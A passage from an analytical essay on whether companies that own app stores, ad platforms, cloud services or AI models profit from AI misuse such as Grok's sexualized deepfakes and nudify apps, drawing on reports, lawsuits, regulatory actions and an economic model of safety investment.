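From January 9, some people who asked Grok for an image on X got a message saying that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images, and that they could subscribe to unlock the feature. A subscription cost $8 a month. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described this as an attempt to make money from sexual abuse. It pointed out that subscribers could still make the images, that everyone on X could still see them, and that the paywall didn't block everyone who hadn't paid.

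The threshold formula partly supports this reading. A free user who makes a forbidden image pays no fee and uses computing power, so refusing the request costs the company little beyond any ad revenue the image would have brought in. If the same user pays $8 a month, a refusal may lose the company that subscription. Meta's penalty bids likewise made banning a suspected scammer more expensive.

X said in its January 14 statement that restricting the feature to subscribers would help hold people accountable if they used Grok to break the law or X's rules. This argument has some merit, because police can trace card payments. The paywall must also have shut out many people, since fewer than 1% of X's users pay for Premium, according to Social Media Today. The Center's 11-day count ended just as the paywall began, so it doesn't measure how far the number of images fell.

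But X's subscriptions are a poor identity check. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is contesting the fine in court with the US government's support. The Commission was worried about users who trust the badge, which is a separate issue from whether police can trace a payment card. Still, a company that mainly wanted to identify its users could have asked them for identification without charging them.

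Neither a profit motive nor a concern for accountability alone explains the whole timeline. X withdrew the feature from paying customers after five days, which does not fit a plan to sell the undressing of strangers, but accountability alone gave it no need to leave the tool open to subscribers until then. The dates would best fit a hurried stopgap, chosen partly because it also sold subscriptions, but nobody has published internal documents on the decision like those from Meta. Figures on how many subscribers X banned or reported to the police would help to assess the accountability explanation, since identifying people is only useful if someone acts on it.

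### What the subscriptions were worth

SpaceX had to publish figures for X and Grok when it prepared to go public in 2026. Social Media Today reports that the two had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, with 4.4 million on X's Premium plans and 1.9 million on Grok's own. Subscription revenue rose by $365 million in 2025.

That $365 million is an increase over 2024, though some coverage makes it look like the total. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) lists it as part of $465 million from AI products and data, alongside $116 million from advertising. Those two amounts add up to $581 million, which almost exactly matches the growth in xAI's revenue from $2.62 billion in 2024 to $3.2 billion in 2025. The figures also stop nine days before the paywall went up, so they include no revenue from it.

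If one in ten of X's 4.4 million Premium subscribers had joined because of the paywall and stayed for a year at $8 a month, they would have paid about $42 million. X would have received somewhat less after app-store commissions, which also gave the two app stores a small financial interest in Grok. xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025, so $42 million would not have changed its finances much.

The costs look larger. SpaceX has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026). Bringing in $500 million at $8 a month would have taken 5.2 million new subscribers paying for a year, more than X's Premium plans had in total. An unknown part of the $500 million covers other disputes, and the company may have expected much less legal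 trouble when it released the feature. But even a tenth of the $500 million would have exceeded the generous estimate of $42 million.

Premise 1, that the company earns money from misuse through a layer it owns, therefore holds only weakly for Grok. Misuse probably brought in some subscription income, but probably not much.

French prosecutors suspect a different financial motive, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. They think Musk may have encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, subscription income is the wrong thing to measure. News coverage at the time of the filing put SpaceX's potential value at $1.75 trillion, and a tenth of one percent of that is $1.75 billion. It would be hard to establish how much a scandal added to the share price, though, and SpaceX lists the scandal as a risk to its business. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that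 inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the company warned in the filing of lawsuits and of "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Indonesia was the first country to block Grok over the images.

### Decisions by regulators and courts up to December 2026

None of the main European inquiries or American lawsuits over the images had produced a decision on whether Musk's companies broke the law.

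Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation in January. In October it moved to the stage of deciding whether X met its legal duties, and it disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also mentions Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualized images of people after X's changes, even when users said the people had not consented.

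The European Commission's inquiry was also still open. Under the Digital Services Act, X must report annually on the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of its three reports mentioned Grok, although Grok was part of the service. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Conflicts of interest can affect these self-assessments too, because the company decides which of its own products to assess. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much if regulators don't enforce the rules they already have.

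American courts had dealt only with preliminary questions:

- In a proposed class action by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual situations, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
- In September xAI failed to block a Minnesota law, in force since August, against apps and websites that let users make such images. It provides for fines of $500,000 a time, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports.
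- On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue SpaceX over Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, according to The Miami Focal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk Companies Over Grok AI's Sexualized Imagery* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* refers to millions of Virginian X account holders whom the company allegedly misled about the safety of their images. Penalties for a million violations would total $2.5 billion. If the court counted only images of identified Virginians, the total might be $2.5 million.

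The threat of such losses seems to have had some effect on enforcement. X acted within 16 days, while governments were opening inquiries and senators were asking Apple and Google to remove its app. Satter and colleagues report that xAI said in January it had added measures to block sexualized images of real people, and that it prevents users from generating such content where it is illegal. A company that adjusts its safeguards to local law is responding to its exposure, though it may also simply think that it should obey the law and otherwise leave people alone. But the changes were incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covers an investigation that found explicit images on Grok's platform in June.

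Musk's ownership of both Grok and X made the problem easier to fix, because his companies could retrain the model, delete the posts and close the accounts without asking anybody else. But it also removed a possible source of resistance, since an independent platform might have disconnected a supplier's chatbot that was filling its pages with images of undressed women. To do the same, X would have had to disconnect its owner's main AI product.

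### Nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores

Apple and Google also develop AI, but in this case their income came from other companies' apps. Most of the evidence comes from the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), part of Campaign for Accountability, an American nonprofit that openly criticizes large technology companies.

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for words associated with undressing people. It tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC, using only free features and AI-generated pictures of fictional women. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. Customers had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million in them, according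 to estimates by the analytics firm AppMagic. Both stores' rules prohibited such apps, yet some were rated suitable for children as young as nine, or for everyone.

TTP counted an app if it could show a woman naked or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. Some were general image and video generators or face-swapping tools that customers used mostly for innocent purposes, so these apps' downloads and revenue are upper limits on the amount of undressing. Several developers said they had never intended such use. But TTP also missed apps, because it didn't try paid features or search all of either store.

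The Tech Transparency Project then repeated the exercise in April and October. In October, researchers examined what a 13-year-old boy could find. They set up four teenage accounts, two for each store, and tested the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that all four accounts could download dozens of the apps, even with parental controls on. Both stores base their age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

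| TTP study | Apps identified | Downloads | Spending in the apps | Commission at 15 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | $18–35 million |
| April 2026 | About 38 | 483 million | $122 million | $18–37 million |
| October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $585 million–$1.17 billion |

(The studies overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The last column is my arithmetic and assumes that all the spending went through the stores.)

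### Whether the commission explains the lax enforcement

Going by the first two studies, it doesn't. Apple and Google together earned $18 to $35 million from January's apps over the apps' whole lives, while Apple alone takes in more than $400 billion a year. One of the apps had more than 10 million downloads but little more than $100,000 in revenue, which would give the stores roughly $15,000 to $30,000. Nobody at Apple or Google who was considering the money would risk bad press for that amount.

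The October figures are much larger, and campaigners have emphasized them. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakenly writes that Apple and Google themselves made $3.9 billion from the apps. That figure is the apps' own revenue. The stores receive a fraction of it, though at $585 million or more, their share is still a large sum.

Most of the revenue probably has little to do with nudity. The October apps averaged 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue, compared with 11 million and $1.8 million in January. Many of the searches used ordinary terms for photo and video editing, so they will have brought up some of the most popular general AI apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that TTP also counted apps that only put people in bikinis or lingerie.

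A store has more to lose by banning a popular general-purpose app, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app brings a store $5 million a year in commission and that 2% of its use is digitally undressing people. If the store bans the app, it loses the full $5 million, less its commission on whatever customers then spend on other apps. If it makes the developer fix the app, it loses only the commission that depends on undressing, perhaps $100,000. A store trying to protect its revenue would therefore ban the small, blatant apps and send warnings to the big ones. A store trying to be fair to honest customers would do the same, so we would need records of how Apple and Google treated individual apps to distinguish the two motives.

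In January, Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 apps (TTP counted 27) and had warned other developers that it would remove their apps if they didn't fix them. Google removed 31. One developer released a corrected Android version the day it replied to TTP, which suggests that at least some of the safeguards took little work to add.

Grok itself raises the same problem on a larger scale. In January, three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's groups asked both app stores to remove Grok and X, and neither did. One possible reason is the commission the stores earn on subscriptions. Another, for Apple, is that xAI was already suing it for allegedly favoring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store, and removing Grok would have given xAI another grievance.

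### What a trial revealed about app review

Apple's general explanation is that dishonest developers trick its reviewers. It told TTP that some add forbidden features after Apple has approved an app, which it called "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". This does happen. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and websites that pass for harmless tools and reveal their real purpose only after installation.

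The best evidence on how well Apple checks apps comes from Epic Games's 2020 lawsuit over Apple's control of the App Store. At the 2021 trial, Apple's witnesses said that about 500 reviewers, helped by software, handled up to 100,000 submissions a week and rejected more than a third. At that peak, each reviewer handles 200 submissions a week, which leaves about 12 minutes for each in normal working hours. A reviewer might well miss a feature in that time if the developer has hidden it behind a payment.

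Some people inside Apple had a low opinion of its review process. The head of its anti-fraud engineering team compared its defenses to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight". In 2012, after an obvious copy of a popular game topped the free app chart, the executive Phil Schiller asked colleagues, "Is no one minding the store?" His example suggests that review failed even for apps whose downloads earned Apple no commission. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, nevertheless found that Apple's control over distribution helped it filter out fraud and objectionable content.

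All this evidence predates AI image generators and covers Apple rather than Google, but it allows a rough comparison of two ways to profit from lax enforcement, earning commissions and saving on reviewers. Apple would need about 500 more reviewers to spend twice as long on every submission. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, more than Apple and Google together earned from January's apps over the apps' entire lives. The saving on reviewers is therefore a stronger financial reason for lax enforcement than the commission. The judge called the App Store's profit margins "extraordinarily high", so Apple could have afforded the extra reviewers.

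TTP found the apps by searching the stores for terms such as "nudify" and testing the results. This method can find even apps that deceived reviewers, so neither the cost of checking every app nor deception by developers explains why TTP found them so easily. The October study involved at most 840 checks (14 searches, 15 results and 4 accounts). At half an hour each, one person working full time could do that in about ten and a half weeks. TTP, a small nonprofit, did it three times in a year, so Apple and Google could have done it every month at negligible cost to them.

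The most likely remaining explanation is low priority. Most of the people the apps harm did not download them, so they have no subscription to cancel. An Apple customer who loses money to a fake banking app will complain to Apple, but a teenager whose classmate used an app to undress her in a photo may never learn which app it was.

### Ads and search suggestions for nudify apps

The stores also helped people find the apps. The searches in TTP's April study returned 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and roughly 40% of them could show women naked or scantily clad. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that both stores ran ads for such apps and that autocomplete suggestions led to more of them, though less often in Google's store than in Apple's. The group's director, Michelle Kuppersmith, said that the companies "are not passive players".

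Search suggestions are usually automatic and largely reflect what other people have typed, so they are weak evidence of anyone's intentions. The ads are more awkward for the companies because a store earns money from running them, on top of any commission. The revenue figures in TTP's studies exclude this income. In October, both stores were still showing ads for nudify apps to the teenage accounts, although they had blocked searches for some of the most explicit terms by then. Google restricted more of these terms after TTP contacted it.

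Meta has also sold ads for nudify apps. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, counted about 8,000 ads for one maker's apps on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of January 2025. That June, Meta sued the maker, a Hong Kong company, to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and said it had repeatedly got around Meta's ad review. The lawsuit probably cost Meta more than the ads had brought in, which is evidence against the idea that Meta was protecting the revenue. But suing one Hong Kong company does little to deter others that can open new accounts under new names, and Meta acted only after outsiders had documented the problem. UltraViolet's *Sign the Letter to AGs*, a campaign page from late 2026, cites a newer report of nearly 300 Meta ads that contained sexual abuse images of children and led to nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

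Meta, an app store and the cloud company that hosts the maker's website can therefore all earn money from the same customer. Each company sees only part of the business and can argue that another was better placed to stop it.

### Removals after outside pressure

Apple and Google repeatedly acted soon after an outsider gave them a list of apps or threatened legal action. The January removals followed TTP's first report. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several within days.

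In October, three days after TTP asked Apple for comment on TTP's third study, Apple rewrote its guidelines to prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. Sherman points out that the old guidelines already prohibited nudify apps. Apple readily recognized violations once others had found them, so the new wording will help only if Apple looks for violations itself.

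This pattern fits a low expected cost of misuse (L in the threshold formula) that rises sharply for an app once a journalist or prosecutor names it. It would also fit two well-meaning companies not knowing about the apps until someone told them. That excuse was reasonable in January but weakened with each report, because TTP had shown the companies which searches to run.

Removal also didn't stop people who had already installed a nudify app from using it. TTP found that such apps kept working on its test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores.

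## Cloud computing sold to customers who misuse AI

A nudify app that Apple or Google removes from its store can continue as a website on rented servers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop AI models and rent out servers, and they earn more when a nudify site or fraud operation they host grows. Cloud computing therefore creates a conflict of interest too, but cloud companies know less about what their customers do than an ad platform knows about its ads, and they probably earn much less from misuse.

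### What a cloud company can see

A customer who rents a bare server can install almost any software on it. The cloud company knows who pays, how much computing and storage the customer uses, and whether anyone has complained, but it doesn't normally know what the software does. If the customer instead pays for answers from a model that the cloud company runs, every question passes through the company's systems, which can check both the question and the answer. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, says that Microsoft advertises content filtering as a feature of the service through which it sells OpenAI's models. When a reseller is involved, the cloud company may know the firm that rents its servers but not that firm's customers.

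Cloud companies usually promise not to look at customers' files, even where they could. Hospitals, banks and law firms keep confidential records on rented servers and would leave a provider that read them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in 2025 that privacy is a fundamental right and that protecting it has business value because customers need to trust the service (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The promise is good for honest customers, but it is also convenient for the company, which can't be expected to act on what it has promised not to read.

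Customer privacy is a poor excuse for hosting a nudify website. Such a site has to advertise what it does to attract paying users, so a cloud company can find out by visiting the front page.

### Nudify websites and their suppliers

In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify websites in 2025 for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Based on the sites' code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery (keeping copies of a site on servers near its visitors) for 62 of the 85. People could sign in to 53 of the 85 with a Google account.

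The figure of 62 combines two companies and two kinds of service, so we can't use it to work out how many sites rented servers from Amazon. We also can't reliably determine from a site's public code where its image generator runs, and generating images takes much more computing than displaying a web page.

The Google figure is more informative because Google doesn't charge websites for its sign-in service, so it would have lost no fees by refusing these sites. Yet nearly as many of them used it as used Amazon's and Cloudflare's services, some of which are paid. As with the app stores, the low priority given to enforcement explains this better than greed does.

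The companies were still involved after the analysis named them. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten of the top sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. Five of the ten used Cloudflare, and six accepted Google log-ins. By August 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) had identified 181 sites with more than 40 million unique visitors a month, 9 million of them at the largest site. The larger total may simply reflect a wider search than Indicator's, and someone who visits three sites may be counted three times.

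### How the money compares with advertising

The magazine WIRED, which covered Lakatos's analysis, reported an estimate that the nudify sites may earn up to $36 million a year. If they spent a quarter of that, $9 million, on Amazon's cloud, they would have supplied less than 0.01% of the cloud business's 2024 revenue, which was more than $100 billion. By comparison, Meta's staff estimated that prohibited ads supplied about 10% of Meta's revenue.

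Cloud companies host other kinds of misuse besides nudify sites, such as fraudulent shops and fake banks. But total revenue from misuse would have to be more than a thousand times as large as this guess to match Meta's proportion. That seems unlikely, because most frauds need little computing and a lot of publicity. The invented investment fund paid $10,000 for its ads and about $50 for its servers. Nudify sites need publicity too, and Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for them on Meta's platforms in 2025. A cloud company's own estimate of its misuse revenue, like the one Meta's staff made, would be far better evidence than this calculation.

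In an ad auction, the runner-up can take a banned advertiser's place, but a cloud company that bans a customer loses the customer's whole bill until it rents the machines to somebody else. It can probably rent out AI chips quickly because they are in great demand. An ordinary web server might stand idle for longer, but it earns very little.

A wrongful ban can do more damage in cloud computing than in advertising. An honest advertiser whom Meta bans by mistake loses a way to find customers, while a hospital that loses its servers may be unable to open its patients' records. In the threshold formula, revenue from the suspect (r) is small for a cloud company, but the harm from blocking an honest customer (g) can be very large. Even a well-meaning cloud company would therefore want strong evidence before it cut anyone off. It could look for that evidence, but an hour of a reviewer's time may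 cost more than the company earns from a small customer in a year. As with the app stores, the money saved on reviewers probably matters more than the revenue from misuse.

### Two cases in which Microsoft acted

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the abuse of its AI services, which included making intimate images of celebrities without their consent. They belonged to a network that had broken into paying customers' accounts and resold the access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that a court allowed the company to seize a website the network relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* lists the Azure OpenAI Service and the image generator DALL-E among the services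 they allegedly abused. Microsoft was therefore protecting both its own cloud business and the models of OpenAI, in which it had invested.

Microsoft made a serious effort against the network, but this is weak evidence about the conflict of interest, because the abusers weren't paying Microsoft and it had a strong financial reason to stop them. When someone runs up charges on a stolen account, either the account's owner or the cloud company has to cover them. One person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers alleged that the network was potentially stealing millions of dollars from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

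On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported allegations that a unit of the Israeli military, a Microsoft customer, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for such surveillance. The company announced a review on August 15, and in September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

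Microsoft's reviewers worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from obtaining. Such commitments do limit what a cloud company can find out, but Microsoft presumably had many of the records that persuaded it before the Guardian published anything.

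Microsoft had been under pressure for months before it cut Israeli access to some of its products. The Associated Press published an investigation in February 2025 into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, and a dozen Microsoft employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance*. The decision is still evidence that cloud companies sometimes turn away a paying customer, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much revenue Microsoft gave up. Smith didn't disclose the amount, and Microsoft kept its other cybersecurity work in Israel.

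The customer could also switch to another provider. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's report that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's questions. If the sources were right, Microsoft lost the business without stopping the surveillance. A cloud company that expects the same outcome has less reason to cut off a customer on its own.

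### Cloud companies that own part of a laboratory

Microsoft, Amazon and Google can also earn money from misuse through the AI laboratories they finance. The FTC's staff studied three of these partnerships using documents that the companies had to hand over, along with public reports:

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Laboratory's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
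|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The laboratory thus returns much of the investment to the cloud company as payment for computing, which the FTC staff call "circular spending". One cloud company had said publicly that it made its investment and its cloud contract separately. But the internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Multiple partnerships also gave the cloud company a share of the laboratory's revenue. According to press reports the staff cite, this includes revenue from customers who buy directly from the laboratory.

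The sums have since grown. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the company and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

Suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 on a laboratory's metered service, and the laboratory spends $400 of that on computing and has $500 left after paying the investor its share of revenue. (These figures, and the percentages below, are invented.)

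| What the cloud company gains | If it only supplies computing | If it is also an investor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% profit on $400 of computing | $120 | $120 |
| 10% of the laboratory's revenue | $0 | $100 |
| 15% stake in the remaining $500 | $0 | $75 |
| Total | $120 | $295 |

An honest customer who spent $1,000 would bring in the same amounts, because none of the three payments depends on how the customer uses the model. The investor gains more than twice as much from the fraudster as an ordinary supplier does, so it loses more when the laboratory closes the account.

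But an investor also has more to lose from a scandal. If bad publicity cut the value of an $8 billion holding by 1%, the investor would lose $80 million, more than twice what the 85 nudify sites may earn in a year. An investor that thinks such a scandal is at all likely should want its laboratory to be strict about misuse.

It is also unclear how much influence the investors have over enforcement. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic when the FTC's staff wrote their report, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. But at least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a chance to advise the laboratory, and at least one cloud company received weekly revenue figures. The report establishes that investors have a financial reason to ask a laboratory to enforce its rules less strictly against a customer, but it is not evidence that any investor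 did so, because the staff were studying competition.

### Proposals to check customers' identities

Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would also have been responsible for foreign resellers of their services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024).

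The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal ignored what access providers actually have to customer information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good cybersecurity practice would work better than identity checks. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

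Since then, American lawmakers have mostly worried about Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to restricted technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Accounts conflict about a second bill, introduced in June. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes mandatory know-your-customer rules, while IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes voluntary reports of suspected misuse.

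The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, in force since November 19, 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers must identify their end users if they serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that supplying advanced chips to such a data center requires a license once the data center provides these companies with more than a set amount of computing. That amount equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A nudify site or a gang of fraudsters needs far fewer, so the license requirement will hardly affect them.

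Microsoft wants the government to go further, and on December 8, 2026, Smith again called for a law requiring American cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behavior. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes screening anyone who obtains computing power on the scale used for the most advanced models or special access to high-risk capabilities, and checking their later activity for signs of serious misuse.

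Microsoft is asking for checks on a profitable group of customers. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) points out that open models create business for cloud companies because many more firms then need to rent computing. The request still makes commercial sense, since a law would also bind Amazon and Google, and a customer Microsoft turned away would have fewer places to go. A large company can also bear the cost of the checks more easily than a small competitor.

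For everyday misuse, identity checks would help most against people who open a new account each time a company closes the old one. Such checks would have done little against the network that Microsoft sued, which used legitimate customers' accounts.

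## Whether owning more layers weakens or strengthens safeguards

The cases so far concern companies that own a layer and earn money when people misuse AI through it, so they don't test premise 4, that a developer without the layer would enforce its rules more strictly. One can reasonably argue that such a developer would be laxer.

### The case for a single owner

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot filter costs $1 million a year and stops scams that would otherwise cost the chatbot's developer $600,000 and an advertising platform $800,000 in complaints and legal fees. If the two are separate companies, the developer would lose $400,000 by installing the filter, so it doesn't, even though together they would gain $400,000. A company that owned both would install it. Separate companies could share the cost, but they would first have to agree on how many of the platform's scams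 came from the chatbot.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the legal economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to AI. When several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on preventing it. The provider of a defective model is hard to hold liable under product liability law, and a contract between the provider and its business customer does nothing for the person harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. A company that fills most of these roles has fewer other parties to shift blame onto.

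A company that owns both the chatbot and the platform where scam ads run can also see more of each scam. When the two have different owners, the chatbot's developer sees a fraudster's request for an investment ad but not what happens to the ad, while the platform's owner sees the ad, the account and the complaints but not the request. A company with both sets of records could work out which requests led to scams and train its model to refuse similar ones.

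A company that has the records may still not use them. Meta missed Horwitz's test scheme in both its writing tool and its auction. Hua and Spier note that platforms in the EU may escape liability for users' illegal content if they aren't aware of it, which gives a company a legal reason not to connect its records.

Finally, a company with more businesses has more to lose from a scandal. A developer whose chatbot helps fraudsters may lose chatbot subscribers, and if it also sells advertising and cloud computing, it may lose customers there too. SpaceX's litigation reserve suggests that the costs of a scandal can exceed the revenue from misuse. But a company loses customers only if they care enough to leave, and Meta's users kept logging in.

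*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is not about safety, finds advantages and disadvantages to merging a model's developer with a company that adapts the model for its own product. When the two are separate, the company pays the developer a fee to use the model, which discourages the company from investing in the adaptation. A merger removes the fee, so the company invests more and gains more experience with the model. But the merged company in the paper must use its own model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits both businesses and their customers if experience with the model is valuable enough, and can hurt them if it isn't. Safety teams may face a similar choice, because experience with a model helps them fix it, but replacing it is sometimes better.

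Separate owners can refuse to do business with each other. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. None of the three owned Parler, so they gave up only a small customer. X and Grok, by contrast, had the same owner. But separate ownership doesn't guarantee strict enforcement, since Apple and Google didn't remove Grok either.

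### Tsoy's model of a provider and competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the reputational damage or the penalty, and the provider suffers nothing directly. The companies make their decisions in this order:

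1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. The provider bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to invest in further safety training of its own.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

The provider invests in safety only because the firms will pay more for a safer model. Let n be the amount of safety data behind the provider's model, where 1 means no extra training, and let k be the amount a firm adds. Then:

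safety of the firm's product: s = k + n^ρ

firm's cost per unit: c = a + b/s^β

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task. The avoidable cost of accidents is b/s^β, where b sets its size and β sets how quickly training reduces it. Everything else is in a.

Each downstream firm has a target level of safety, which depends on its costs and its competitors. If the provider's safety training falls short of that target, the firm makes up the difference. The finished product is therefore just as safe when the provider does less training, as long as the firms still do some themselves. But reaching the same level of safety costs more, because each firm has to repeat work the provider could have done once.

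The provider invests too little in training because it pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and each firm then keeps part of what the training saves. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider pays the whole cost of its training and collects half of the benefit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more training, but negotiating fees separately doesn't lead to that outcome.

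Tsoy compares this outcome with the investments that would maximize the combined profit of the provider and all the firms, as a common owner would want. The table gives an example with invented values. Ten firms have fairly similar products, and a unit of training data costs everyone the same. Both sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is ½, β is 1, and b is set so that each separate firm's target is 8.

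| | Separate companies | Investments that maximize combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's training (n) | 6.25 | 18.6 |
| Safety this gives each product (√n) | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Each firm's own training (k) | 5.5 | 0 |
| Safety of the finished product (s) | 8 | 4.3 |

Under common ownership, the provider trains its model about three times as much, but the finished product is only about half as safe, and the avoidable accident cost per unit is 86% higher. This is because separate travel agencies compete: one that reduces its accident costs can take business from the other nine, so it invests heavily in doing so. A common owner gains nothing by moving customers from one of its agencies to another.

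In this example, safety falls because the common owner has bought ten competing travel agencies as well as the provider, which ends the competition among the agencies. The example therefore doesn't show that vertical integration by itself halves safety. A provider that bought one agency would still have nine others to compete with, a case that Tsoy doesn't analyze. The example does show that a single owner can provide more upstream safety but less of the safety that customers experience.

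An appendix to the paper also weakens the argument that separate companies leave costs to each other. In its model, if the law moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and the investments stay the same, because the companies can bargain over who pays. New liability for the provider usually increases safety training, but can reduce it if most accidents are unavoidable, because the extra cost then makes the whole business less profitable.

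### How a weak rule can lower safety

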